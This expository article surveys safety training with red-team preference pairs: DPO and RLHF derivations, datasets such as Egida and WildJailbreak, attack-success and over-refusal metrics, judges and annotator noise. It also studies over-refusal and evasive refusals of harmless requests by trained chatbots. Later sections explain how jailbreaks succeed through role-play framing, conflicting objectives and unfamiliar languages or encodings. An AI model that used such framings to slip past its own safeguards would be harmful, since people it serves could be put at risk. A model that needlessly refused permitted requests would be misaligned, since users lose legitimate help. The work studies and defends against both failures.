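# Red-team and adversarial prompts in preference data for chatbot safety

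## How harmful requests enter preference training

A chatbot built on a large language model gets most of its abilities from predicting text, and that text includes abuse and fraud manuals. Before release, developers train the model further to make it helpful and to keep it from assisting with harm. Much of this training uses preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two answers, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. Preference optimisation is the general name for training a model to favour the preferred answers. For safety, developers take many of the prompts from red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model produce harmful output, by hand or automatically. The preferred answer is then typically a refusal, and the rejected answer is the kind of harmful text the red-teamers were seeking.

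Preference pairs built from red-team prompts can change how often a model refuses, but researchers dispute how far the change reaches. Some believe these comparisons teach a model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Critics suspect that the model picks up surface patterns instead. Others would rather treat safety as a constraint than as one more preference. Judging between these views requires knowing what a pair contains, how training uses it and how researchers count failures.

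### From a red-team log to a preference pair

Suppose a tester asks a chatbot for a private individual's home address, and the chatbot supplies one. To turn this exchange into a preference pair, the developer needs another answer to the same prompt, such as a short reply that declines and explains why giving out addresses can put people in danger. The refusal gets the label "preferred" and the answer with the address gets the label "rejected". The record contains only the prompt, the two answers and their labels, with no rule about privacy and no reason for the ranking, so the model has to learn any general lesson from many such examples.

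Red-team labels sometimes must be reversed before they are used in preference training. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had red-teamers pick the more harmful of two answers, so the preferred answer is the one they did not pick.

In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center gathered 2,949 harmful requests from nine public datasets, reviewed them by hand, removed duplicates and sorted them into 27 topics. They then recast the requests in about twenty styles of attack, which expanded the collection, named Egida, to 61,830 prompts. They set aside some topics and styles for testing and gave the remaining prompts to four open models. Each unsafe answer became the rejected response in a preference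 pair. The preferred response came from one of two unrelated models, Mistral 7B or Phi 3 Small, and the team gave priority to Mistral's safe replies because they tended to be more elaborate. The resulting datasets, one per model, contained between 2,153 and 6,410 pairs.

Under this design, a prompt that the model already refuses adds no pair to its training data, because there is no unsafe answer to reject. The pairs therefore cluster around the kinds of requests that the model answers unsafely, and a safer starting model yields fewer of them.

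Ordinary preference data is messier because the more helpful answer can easily be the unsafe one. For example, a reply that gives out an address helps the person who asked for it. Training on helpfulness labels alone would then push the model towards the harmful reply. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs in which annotators recorded which answer is more helpful and, separately, whether each answer is safe. It swaps the labels when the more helpful answer is unsafe and the other is safe, and it discards pairs in which both answers are unsafe.

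### Direct, adversarial and borderline prompts

Asking for the address in plain words is a direct harmful request because the aim is open. The same request becomes an adversarial prompt, or jailbreak, when it is put inside a role-play where a fictional detective needs the address for the story. The harm is the same, and only the framing has changed, to get past the model's refusal. A borderline prompt is a harmless request that resembles a harmful one in wording or form. An example is asking how to find the office address of one's own member of parliament, which also seeks a named person's address.

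*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes WildJailbreak, a dataset with four kinds of prompt: harmful and harmless requests, each in a plain and a disguised version. GPT-4 wrote the plain harmful prompts, and an automated tool then disguised them with combinations of tactics that real users had tried. Each disguised harmful prompt keeps the response written for its plain version, so the model is trained to respond to both in the same way. According to *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026), the dataset has 82,728 disguised harmful prompts and 78,710 disguised harmless ones. WildJailbreak has only one response per prompt, which suits it to supervised fine-tuning. To make preference pairs, a developer would have to add rejected responses.

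One reason to write nearly eighty thousand harmless prompts that look like attacks is to keep a model from treating length as a sign of harm. In the samples used in *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, direct harmful requests average about 18 tokens (words or fragments of words), while disguised harmful prompts average 142. The samples come from different datasets, so the comparison is rough, but with a gap that large, a model could do well in training by refusing anything long and elaborate. The disguised harmless prompts average 191 tokens, so a model that did this would wrongly refuse them.

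### The reward-model route

To learn from pairs, a training method has to connect a choice between two answers to some quantity that it can adjust. Most methods do so with the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used since the 1950s to turn the results of pairwise contests into scores, for instance in ranking chess players. Give every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. The probability that answer $y_1$ beats answer $y_2$ is then

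$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. If the refusal scores 2 and the harmful answer scores 0, the refusal wins with probability 0.88. Scores of 102 and 100 give exactly the same result, because only the difference counts.

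Nobody knows the true scores. On the older training route, developers estimate them with a separate reward model, a model trained on preference pairs to score answers. It usually starts as a copy of the chatbot with an extra layer that outputs one number. For each pair, with $y_w$ as the preferred answer (the "winner") and $y_l$ as the rejected one (the "loser"), training lowers the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

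which shrinks as the gap between the two scores grows in the right direction.

The chatbot then writes fresh answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the chatbot towards answers with high scores. Left alone, this process can go wrong, since a reward model is reliable only on text similar to what it has already scored. The objective therefore includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

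$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the chatbot in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and the chatbot's answers. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the chatbot's probabilities have moved from the frozen copy's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly to penalize that movement. In practice the program subtracts $\beta(\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x))$ from each answer's score. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) add in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty also preserves variety and keeps the model from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. In safety training, that answer might be a stock refusal.

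### The DPO route

Running a reward model and reinforcement learning together takes a lot of compute and is often unstable. Rafailov and colleagues developed Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

The derivation begins with a fact about the penalised objective above: it has an exact solution. The best possible model multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and then divides by a constant $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving that equation for the score gives

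$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

with $\pi^*$ for the best model. The trouble is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible answer, which is far too costly to compute. But Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two scores, and both answers belong to the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that contains nothing but probabilities from two language models:

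$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

The symbols are these:

- $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it.
- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected answer.
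- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$, and $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters.
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the frozen starting model gives to the same answer.
- $\Delta(y)$ is the change in an answer's log-probability since the start of training.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that controls how strongly the training ties the model to its start; Rafailov and colleagues use 0.1 by default.
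- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

Using the reference model implicitly penalizes drift, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out, so there is no separate penalty term.

Take the request for the home address again, with $\beta = 0.1$ and the following invented log-probabilities.

| Answer | Starting model | After training | Change |
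|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal (preferred) | −20 | −12 | +8 |
| Harmful answer (rejected) | −15 | −30 | −15 |

A log-probability of −20 corresponds to about two chances in a billion. Any exact wording of a whole reply has a very low probability because so many other wordings are possible, so what matters is how the two replies compare. The starting model is about 148 times as likely to produce the harmful text as the refusal, since $e^{5} \approx 148$.

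Before training, the model is identical to the starting model, so both values of $\Delta$ are 0 and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = \log 2 \approx 0.693$. Every pair begins at this loss, however likely the starting model is to give the harmful answer, because the loss depends only on how far the model has moved from the starting model. After training, $\Delta$ is 8 for the refusal and $-15$ for the harmful answer, so the margin is $0.1 \times (8 + 15) = 2.3$. Since $\sigma(2.3)$ is about 0.91, the loss has fallen to about 0.10.

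A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting point because it reaches the same margin with a smaller shift. With $\beta = 0.5$, the value Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, a combined shift of 4.6 would have been enough, whereas $\beta = 0.1$ took 23.

The size of each training step also depends on how badly the model currently ranks the pair. In the example, the weight on this pair falls from 0.5 to about 0.09, so pairs that the model has already learned have less effect on it. Rafailov and colleagues found this weighting important because, when they raised the probability of preferred answers and lowered that of rejected ones without it, the model's summaries degenerated into one repeated word. Even with the weighting, the margin measures only how the preferred answer's probability changes relative to the rejected one's, so a refusal can become less likely while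 the loss falls. Critics of the method base their arguments on this weakness.

The original DPO experiments covered sentiment control, post summarisation and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. They are a fair test of whether the method fits preferences, but they provide little evidence about how well the trained models resist attack.

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same material differently. It shows the model only the preferred answer and lowers $-\log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$, which drops from 20 to 12 in the example. The harmful answer does not appear in the formula, so the loss would be 12 whether that answer's log-probability were −30 or had stayed at −15. Although probabilities must add up to one, a likelier refusal need not make the harmful answer less likely, because a log-probability of −12 is a probability of about six in a million, which leaves ample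 room for other answers. A result from supervised fine-tuning therefore does not automatically carry over to preference training, or the other way round, even when the prompts are the same.

### Two error rates

Researchers measure the outcome mainly with two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts in a test that draw an unsafe answer:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{harmful prompts that draw an unsafe answer}}{\text{all harmful prompts in the test}}.$$

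Over-refusal means declining a harmless request, and the over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts, usually borderline ones, that the model declines.

A model that refuses every prompt has an attack success rate of 0%, but it is useless because its over-refusal rate is 100%. A model that answers every prompt has an over-refusal rate of 0% and an attack success rate of 100%. A model that ignores the prompt and refuses at random half the time scores 50% on each measure. The two rates add up to 100% for any model that refuses without regard to content and complies fully when it does not refuse. Training has taught the model to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones only if this sum falls. A fall in attack success alone could mean that the model refuses more often regardless of content.

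Even together, the two rates don't measure all of the loss in helpfulness, since a model can still answer a harmless question but answer it worse than before. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a common remedy, in which an automatic judge compares the model's answers to ordinary queries with those of a reference model.

The attack success rate also depends on how attempts are counted. Some studies make several attempts per harmful request and report the average success rate, while others count a request as a success for the attacker if any attempt works. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the first method gives an expected rate of 10%, but the second gives about 65% with ten attempts per request. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) liken such mismatches to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on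 a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, a comparison that would be invalid however many patients took part. They argue that rates are comparable only when they estimate the same underlying quantity, which depends on the harmful requests in the test, the conditions of the attack, the definition of success and the counting method.

### Who decides that an answer is unsafe

A test with thousands of prompts produces more answers than people can read, so a program usually labels them. This program, called an automatic judge, takes a prompt and an answer and returns 1 if the attack succeeded or 0 if it failed.

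The crudest judges look for keywords, typically stock refusal phrases. They need little compute, but they err in both directions. They count an answer that opens with an apology and then complies as a refusal, and they count a rambling answer with no useful content as a success for the attacker. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* reports that these filters often misjudge answers. Researchers still use them in tests of over-refusal, which check only whether the model declined. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues, for example, used keyword matching on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that look toxic.

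Most recent work uses a language model to judge whether answers are unsafe. Some of these judges are general models such as GPT-4 that follow written instructions, and others are classifiers trained for the task. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues used the classifier Llama-Guard-3-8B to label answers in their safety tests and checked its labels against human ones. Five of the authors labelled answers to 1,000 requests as safe, unsafe or uncertain, with three of them rating each answer. Excluding the uncertain cases, the classifier agreed with the human raters 77.67% of the time. The humans agreed with one another slightly less often, 75.48% of the time. Some of the disagreement arises because people differ over what counts as unsafe, and agreement was lower on misinformation than on topics such as illegal weapons. The raters were also a narrow sample of human opinion, since all five were colleagues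 at one research centre.

The instructions given to a judge also matter. In one sample dialogue from Rafailov and colleagues, a user asks for a billionaire's residential address. The model trained with DPO refused, while the dataset's preferred answer gave some background on the man and his family but not the address. GPT-4, instructed to pick the more helpful reply, chose the refusal and cited its emphasis on privacy and the law. This is only one example, but if a judge counts caution as helpfulness, a helpfulness test could miss the loss of helpfulness it should detect.

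A judge can make different mistakes on different models, which can distort comparisons more than making the same mistakes on all of them would. Suppose model A gives unsafe answers to 10% of harmful prompts and model B to 15%, and the judge catches 90% of the unsafe answers from both. Model A often explains at length why a request is dangerous, and the judge mistakes 10% of its safe answers for harmful ones. Model B's refusals are curt, and the judge misreads only 2% of its safe answers. The measured unsafe rates are then 18% for A and about 15% for B, so the safer model looks worse. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore distinguish the judge's rulings from those of the ideal expert it stands in for, which testers generally can't access directly.

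It is still hard to tell how large the problem is in published work. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* finds that no judging strategy clearly matches human judgment best, even when several judges vote. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) concludes that a reported attack success rate can depend more on the judge than on the attack. It proposes replacing the single open-ended verdict with several simpler tasks for a language model, which avoids false alarms but misses some successful attacks. The experiments used only judges of 8 to 12 billion parameters and similarly small target models, so the size of the effect with larger judges is unknown.

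## The case for red-team comparisons as safety training

Supporters of red-team comparisons argue that people recognise harm more easily than they can define it. Most people could pick the worse of two answers to a request for a stranger's address, even though nobody has written a definition of harm that covers every request a chatbot might receive. Supporters therefore say developers should collect thousands of these choices from conversations in which someone is trying hard to provoke a harmful answer, so that the model can learn when to decline.

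Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic expected human feedback to be most useful where people have "complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate". They gave their crowdworkers no definition of harm and did not screen them by how well their labels matched other people's. They hoped that a large, varied dataset would be about as cost-effective as a smaller one with carefully checked labels.

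Three studies from 2022 and 2024 are best read as a historical record of what the method achieved, because developers have since replaced all the models used in the studies.

### Two sets of comparisons

In Bai and colleagues' study, crowdworkers chatted with 52-billion-parameter language models that offered two answers at every turn. Workers on the helpfulness task picked the better answer and continued from it, while red-teamers did the same with the more harmful answer, so their conversations tended to become more harmful as they went on. The first batch contained 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-team comparisons. Later batches added 74,000 helpfulness comparisons but only 2,000 red-team comparisons, so nearly all the safety data came from attacks on the earliest model.

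The team then trained reward models on these choices. A reward model trained mainly on one quality did much worse than chance at predicting choices about the other. Random guessing would be right near 50% of the time, so a model well below that must be systematically scoring the wrong answer higher. For example, when a user asks for help with a robbery, the answer that looks most helpful is usually the one labelled worse in the red-team data.

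Reward models trained on both sets favoured helpful answers to ordinary requests and polite refusals of harmful ones. Larger reward models did better on both at once, and the exact proportions of the mixture affected them less. Another research group had published conversations with each chatbot reply labelled for harm. The reward model gave the harmful replies clearly lower scores, although they probably differed a good deal from its training data.

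The finished chatbots, too, were far easier to red-team when trained only for helpfulness than when trained on both helpfulness and red-team comparisons. Those trained on both remained very helpful, although earlier versions had overreacted to sensitive questions. Because the two kinds of chatbot differed mainly in whether their training included red-team comparisons, this is fairly good evidence that the comparisons made the chatbots harder to red-team. It is weaker evidence that they resist attacks in general, because crowdworkers both supplied the training data and judged the results.

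### Attacks on four kinds of model

A companion study examined how safety changes with the size of the model. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, collected 38,961 attacks from 324 crowdworkers in the United States. Each attack was a short conversation, after which the worker rated its success from 0 to 4. The workers did not know which of four kinds of model they were facing:

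- a plain language model, with one sample conversation to show it the format;
- a prompted model, with 14 sample conversations in which an assistant behaves well;
- a rejection-sampling model, which writes 16 answers and shows only the two that a reward model ranks as least harmful;
- a model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward-model route, against the same kind of reward model.

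Each kind of model came in three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. The prompted model was about as easy to attack as the plain one. This surprised the team, because earlier tests with fixed prompts had suggested that the sample conversations made models safer. Supporters can find some encouragement in the result, because people who adapted their attacks to the model found weaknesses that the fixed prompts had missed.

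Only the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew. The plain and prompted models were not trained on red-team comparisons, so there was little reason to expect extra size to make them safer. Rejection sampling doesn't train the chatbot either. It uses the reward model to score finished answers, and was already the strongest defence at the smallest size. RLHF trains the chatbot itself to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A larger chatbot, paired in this study with a larger reward model, probably learns to do this better. At 52 billion parameters, the RLHF models had caught up with rejection sampling. Ganguli and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits their results.

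The trend also depends on how the conversations are scored. It appears when a reward model scores them by the most harmful reply in each. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the RLHF models were trained to raise this kind of score. When the attackers rated their own success, there was no clear trend with size for any kind of model. Bai and colleagues had already seen a chatbot learn to score well on the particular reward model used to train it. They split their comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, and used one to train a chatbot and the other to check it. The two scores agreed early in training and then diverged, with the reward model used for training giving the higher score. So larger RLHF models may have become safer in ways that attackers failed to notice, or they may simply have become better at getting high scores from a reward model.

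Rejection sampling was the hardest defence to attack at any size, by both measures, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose that each of a chatbot's candidate answers to a prompt independently has a 50% chance of being harmful, and that the reward model ranks them perfectly. A red-teamer who sees two unselected answers will see at least one harmful answer 75% of the time. If the red-teamer instead sees the two least harmful of sixteen answers, one or both will be harmful only if at least fifteen of the sixteen are, which happens fewer than three times in ten thousand. Even if each candidate has a 90% chance of being harmful, selection cuts the red-teamer's chance of seeing a harmful answer from 99% to about 51%.

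The selection probably also explains why these models tended to be evasive. An answer that dodges the question is unlikely to do harm, so it has a good chance of ranking near the top. Ganguli and colleagues report the evasiveness as an impression from reading the conversations and give no figure for it. The procedure does not train the chatbot, which has to write sixteen answers for every question.

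None of the defences was complete, and both rejection sampling and RLHF still produced many harmful replies. When Anthropic staff attacked the models informally, they also found successful methods, including role-play, that were missing from the crowdworkers' data.

### A near-perfect score in 2024

By 2024, developers could skip the reward model and optimise a chatbot directly on preference pairs. Alami, Almansoori and colleagues (2024) did this in *Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety*, using Falcon 11B, an open model from their own laboratory, the Technology Innovation Institute. They trained versions of the model with DPO and ten related methods on 47,077 pairs from a public dataset, each with a safer and a less safe answer. The overall safety score rose from 57.64% to 99.90%.

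That figure combines two parts of a test called ALERT, one with about 14,000 direct harmful requests and the other with about 31,000 adversarial prompts. The classifier Llama Guard 3 judged the answers. The table shows four of the methods beside the starting model. It also includes two tests of general ability: IFEval, which measures how well a model follows instructions, and MATH, a set of mathematics problems.

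| Version of Falcon 11B | Safe answers, direct requests | Attack success rate, adversarial prompts | IFEval | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 64.42% | 45.60% | 0.387 | 0.012 |
| DPO | 99.30% | 1.04% | 0.373 | 0.004 |
| Robust DPO | 99.86% | 0.06% | 0.387 | 0.002 |
| IPO | 99.87% | 0.07% | 0.274 | 0.005 |
| NCA | 97.97% | 3.47% | 0.371 | 0.015 |

Robust DPO assumes that some of the labels are wrong. IPO aims for a fixed gap between the two answers, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens. Noise contrastive alignment (NCA) adds terms for each answer's own probability to the term for the gap. Not every method worked. ORPO raised the share of safe answers to direct requests by only two percentage points.

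Alami and colleagues highlight a drop in mathematics scores, but the starting model could hardly do the mathematics. It scored 0.012, or about one problem in eighty, so the fall to 0.004 under DPO is weak evidence of how the training would affect a capable model. The IPO version's drop in instruction following, from 0.387 to 0.274, looks more serious. NCA kept or slightly improved most of the general scores and gave up some safety, which is why the team recommends it as the best balance.

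A larger problem is that the study doesn't test for over-refusal, so we can't tell from the safety figures whether Falcon learned to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The judge is also the classifier that Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues found to disagree fairly often with human raters, so differences of a fraction of a percentage point between the best methods are hard to interpret. The study does establish that preference optimisation can make a small model that often assists with harm stop doing so on a large standard test.

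### How well annotators recognise harm

This approach depends on annotators recognizing harm. Bai and colleagues checked this afterward by comparing their researchers' labels with the crowdworkers' on about 320 pairs of answers. The two groups agreed about 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The sample came from the combined dataset, so the figure covers judgments of helpfulness as well as harm.

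Agreement of 63% is less damning than it sounds if the mistakes are independent. Suppose each pair has a right answer and each rater finds it with probability $a$. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$a^2 + (1-a)^2 = 0.63,$$

which gives $a \approx 0.75$. On these assumptions, each rater is wrong on roughly a quarter of the pairs. That is a lot of noise, but there is still a clear signal to learn from.

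Ganguli and colleagues measured harm more directly by having three reviewers rate how far each of 1,000 of the attacks had succeeded in making the assistant say something bad. Agreement was low by Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.32 on the five-point scale with the original attacker's rating included, 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to success or failure, and 0.55 when the attacker's rating was also left out. The reviewers apparently saw the attacks somewhat differently from the people who wrote them.

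Judging some harms requires expertise. A crowdworker can recognise an insult, but needs to know engineering or chemistry to judge whether instructions for making a weapon or a drug would work, and Ganguli and colleagues did not know whether their workers had that knowledge. The task itself can also cause errors. In early trials of an alternative design, Bai and colleagues noticed that workers sometimes became confused when they had to provoke harmful answers and then pick the least harmful one.

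About 50 of the 324 workers in Ganguli and colleagues' study produced roughly 80% of the attacks. Some workers finished more paid tasks by reusing templates, changing only a word or two to make many near-identical attacks. The study's statistical checks suggest that neither prolific workers nor unusually skilled ones explain its main results. But those checks concern which models were easier to attack, and they can't make up for harms that those 50 people never thought of or a blind spot that several of them shared.

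A more recent analysis tests whether individual people judge harm consistently. *PluriHarms* (2026) introduces a dataset for studying disagreement, in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched this dataset for prompts with the same meaning but different wording and found three pairs. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points on a 100-point scale. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to an equivalent request in different technical language.

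Three pairs of prompts are weak evidence for a general rate, and *PluriHarms* deliberately selects prompts on which people disagree. Ratings may well be steadier on ordinary red-team data, which includes open requests for help with crime. Annotators in preference training also compare two answers to one prompt, which Ghafouri and colleagues accept can be a more direct task than rating an abstract question.

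The more troubling finding is that the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts as less harmful, by about 13 points on average. Leaving out highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the prompts. Part of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings may be arithmetical, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. If the link is real, however, adding more annotators of the same kind will not correct the average. Screening annotators by background would not help much either, because demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency.

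### What the preferred answers contained

Even a correct comparison can leave a bad answer in the preferred position. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, audited the public version of Bai and colleagues' data, which developers had by then used to train more than 200 models. The auditors, at McGill University and the research institute Mila in Montreal, read 4,200 of the answers that the red-team labels marked as preferred and sorted them into three groups:

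- 11.8% were acceptable, because the model declined for safety reasons or explained why the subject was harmful;
- 44.5% were unhelpful, because the model misunderstood, repeated the question or produced nonsense;
- 43.7% were harmful, and had won only because the other answer was worse.

The auditors labelled each conversation once and did the labelling themselves, so their percentages have some of the same uncertainty as the labels they examined. Supporters could also object that the audit applies an absolute standard to data that was only meant to show which of two answers is better. Preferring a harmful answer to a worse one is not a labelling error, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores. That defence works for the reward model's ranking, but less well for a chatbot that has to write its own answers, since only about one preferred answer in eight shows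 a proper way to decline.

The audit also tested what models learn from this material. The team trained three versions of each of three small models that had little earlier safety training: one on the helpfulness data alone, one on the full dataset, and one on a filtered dataset that excluded every conversation whose prompt contained any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". Training used supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers and then DPO, so the results do not isolate the effect of preference training. The team tested the models on XSTest, which mixes unsafe prompts with safe ones that resemble them, and counted refusals with a keyword search. The table leaves out the filtered versions. Its last column adds the over-refusal rate to the percentage of unsafe prompts that the model did not refuse. This sum is below 100 only when the model refuses a larger share of the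 unsafe prompts than of the safe ones.

| Model and training data | Refuses unsafe prompts | Refuses safe prompts | Sum of the two error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, helpfulness only | 0.1% | 0.1% | 100.0 |
| GPT-2 Large, full dataset | 61.2% | 33.7% | 72.5 |
| Pythia 2.8B, helpfulness only | 1.4% | 0.1% | 98.7 |
| Pythia 2.8B, full dataset | 44.2% | 16.0% | 71.8 |
| OPT 2.7B, helpfulness only | 1.0% | 0.1% | 99.2 |
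| OPT 2.7B, full dataset | 62.5% | 26.0% | 63.4 |

The sums are not in the paper, but they follow from its figures, and they are more favorable to the method than the audit's overall tone. All three models became better at separating harmful prompts from harmless ones. Some of the "refusals" were expressions of confusion, such as an apology for not understanding the question. But confusion that affected all prompts equally would leave the sum at 100, so it can't explain the improvement.

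Training on red-team comparisons also made models refuse many safe prompts, far more often for some groups than for others. Chehbouni and colleagues took 50 prompts about discrimination and varied the group that each one mentioned. Among the safe versions, GPT-2 Large trained on the full dataset refused 92% of those about African Americans and 88% of those about Hispanic people, compared with 20% for "older" and 30% for "young". Terms such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the red-team part of the dataset, whereas "old" and "young" appeared more often in the helpfulness part. Models trained on the filtered dataset refused safe prompts less often for almost all the groups. This pattern could happen even if every label was correct, because red-teamers had mentioned some groups mainly in hostile conversations and the models learned the association.

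### How much noise training can absorb

Supporters have a reply to all this, and Bai and colleagues built it into their design: varied data and larger models can tolerate noisy labels. The mathematics is on their side when mistakes are random. Let $p$ be the probability that a careful judge prefers answer A to answer B, and suppose that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels flip by accident. The probability that the recorded label favours A is then

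$$(1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

If $p$, the true rate of preference for A, is above 0.5, A still wins most recorded comparisons as long as fewer than half the labels flip, though by a smaller margin. For example, if $p$ is 0.9 and a quarter of the labels flip, the recorded preference for A drops to 0.7, which is still easy to detect with enough data.

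*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that reward models kept their accuracy until 30–40% of the labels had been flipped at random, although their predictions became less decisive. The 63% agreement implies an error rate of about a quarter, which would fall within that limit. Harm may also be easier for reward models to learn than other qualities. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on general preference data with varying amounts of corruption. The model's accuracy on the safety part of a standard test stayed between 74% and 90% except when all the labels were random.

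Bai and colleagues' largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, even though it had learned only from crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' individual mistakes seem to have partly cancelled out. The evidence that larger models tolerate wrong labels better is less direct. Bai and colleagues showed that larger reward models handle different mixtures of data better and are harder for a chatbot to exploit, but neither result tests tolerance of wrong labels.

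Mistakes that follow a pattern can teach the reward model the wrong preference. If annotators misjudge 60% of the pairs in which a harmful request uses dry technical language, $1-2\varepsilon$ is negative for those pairs. The labels then favor the worse response more often than not, and collecting more of them only makes the reward model more confident in the error. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) tested label flips that depend on the content of each example, and DPO was among the methods that deteriorated fastest as the share of flipped labels grew. Methods designed for noisy labels deteriorated less, and the most resilient method estimates how likely each label is to be wrong.

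Real preference data seems to contain patterned errors. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that the 20% of pairs with the weakest preferences made a reward model worse, and that reversing their labels made it better. Reversing them would be unlikely to help unless many were wrong. As a modest precaution, Bai and colleagues had discarded comparisons in which the worker reported only the faintest preference. Ghafouri and colleagues propose going further by filtering out or giving less weight to annotators who contradict themselves, but they have not yet shown that this produces a better reward model.

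## The case that preference training teaches surface patterns

The critics' main objection is that a model can rank every preference pair correctly by learning what harmful requests usually look like and how refusals usually begin. Such a model refuses to give out a stranger's home address because the request resembles others in its training data, and it may supply the address when the same request comes in an unfamiliar form. Even cleanly labeled pairs cannot rule this out, because they record which answer was preferred but not why.

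*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes the habit to fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with refusals, which it says teaches a model to react to linguistic cues in the requests, including harmless ones that also appear in ordinary questions. This account concerns supervised fine-tuning, but the McGill and Mila audit found something similar after supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, when small models refused safe questions that mentioned groups common in the red-team conversations.

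### Conflict and coverage

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two explanations for why adversarial prompts work on models that refuse the same request when it is stated plainly.

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" describes two ways safety training fails and calls the first competing objectives. Developers train one model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These aims don't conflict on most prompts, but an attacker can write a prompt where refusing would mean disobeying an innocent-looking instruction or producing an unlikely continuation. The model complies if the other aims outweigh refusal. Role-play works partly this way, since a model that refuses has to drop the character it was told to play.

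The other explanation, mismatched generalisation, is that safety data covers far fewer languages, formats and encodings than pretraining text does. A model may therefore understand a request for the home address in a language where it never learned to refuse such requests.

To test these ideas, the team built attacks and tried them on models that included GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. The harmful requests were 32 prompts drawn from the two developers' own red-teaming and 317 written by GPT-4. The attacks succeeded on all 32 and on over 96% of the prompts overall. An attack counted as successful if the answer was on topic, whether or not it was accurate. When the team removed the conflict from two attacks but kept their general form, GPT-4 refused again, so odd wording alone does not explain the result. Developers have since replaced both models. They had trained them with several methods at once,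 so the experiment can't show how much preference pairs contributed to the failures.

Wei and colleagues also argued that larger models would not solve the problem, because the conflict between objectives comes from the training goal itself, and gaps in coverage may widen as a model understands more kinds of input. They concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, which they call safety-capability parity.

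### Refusals a few words deep

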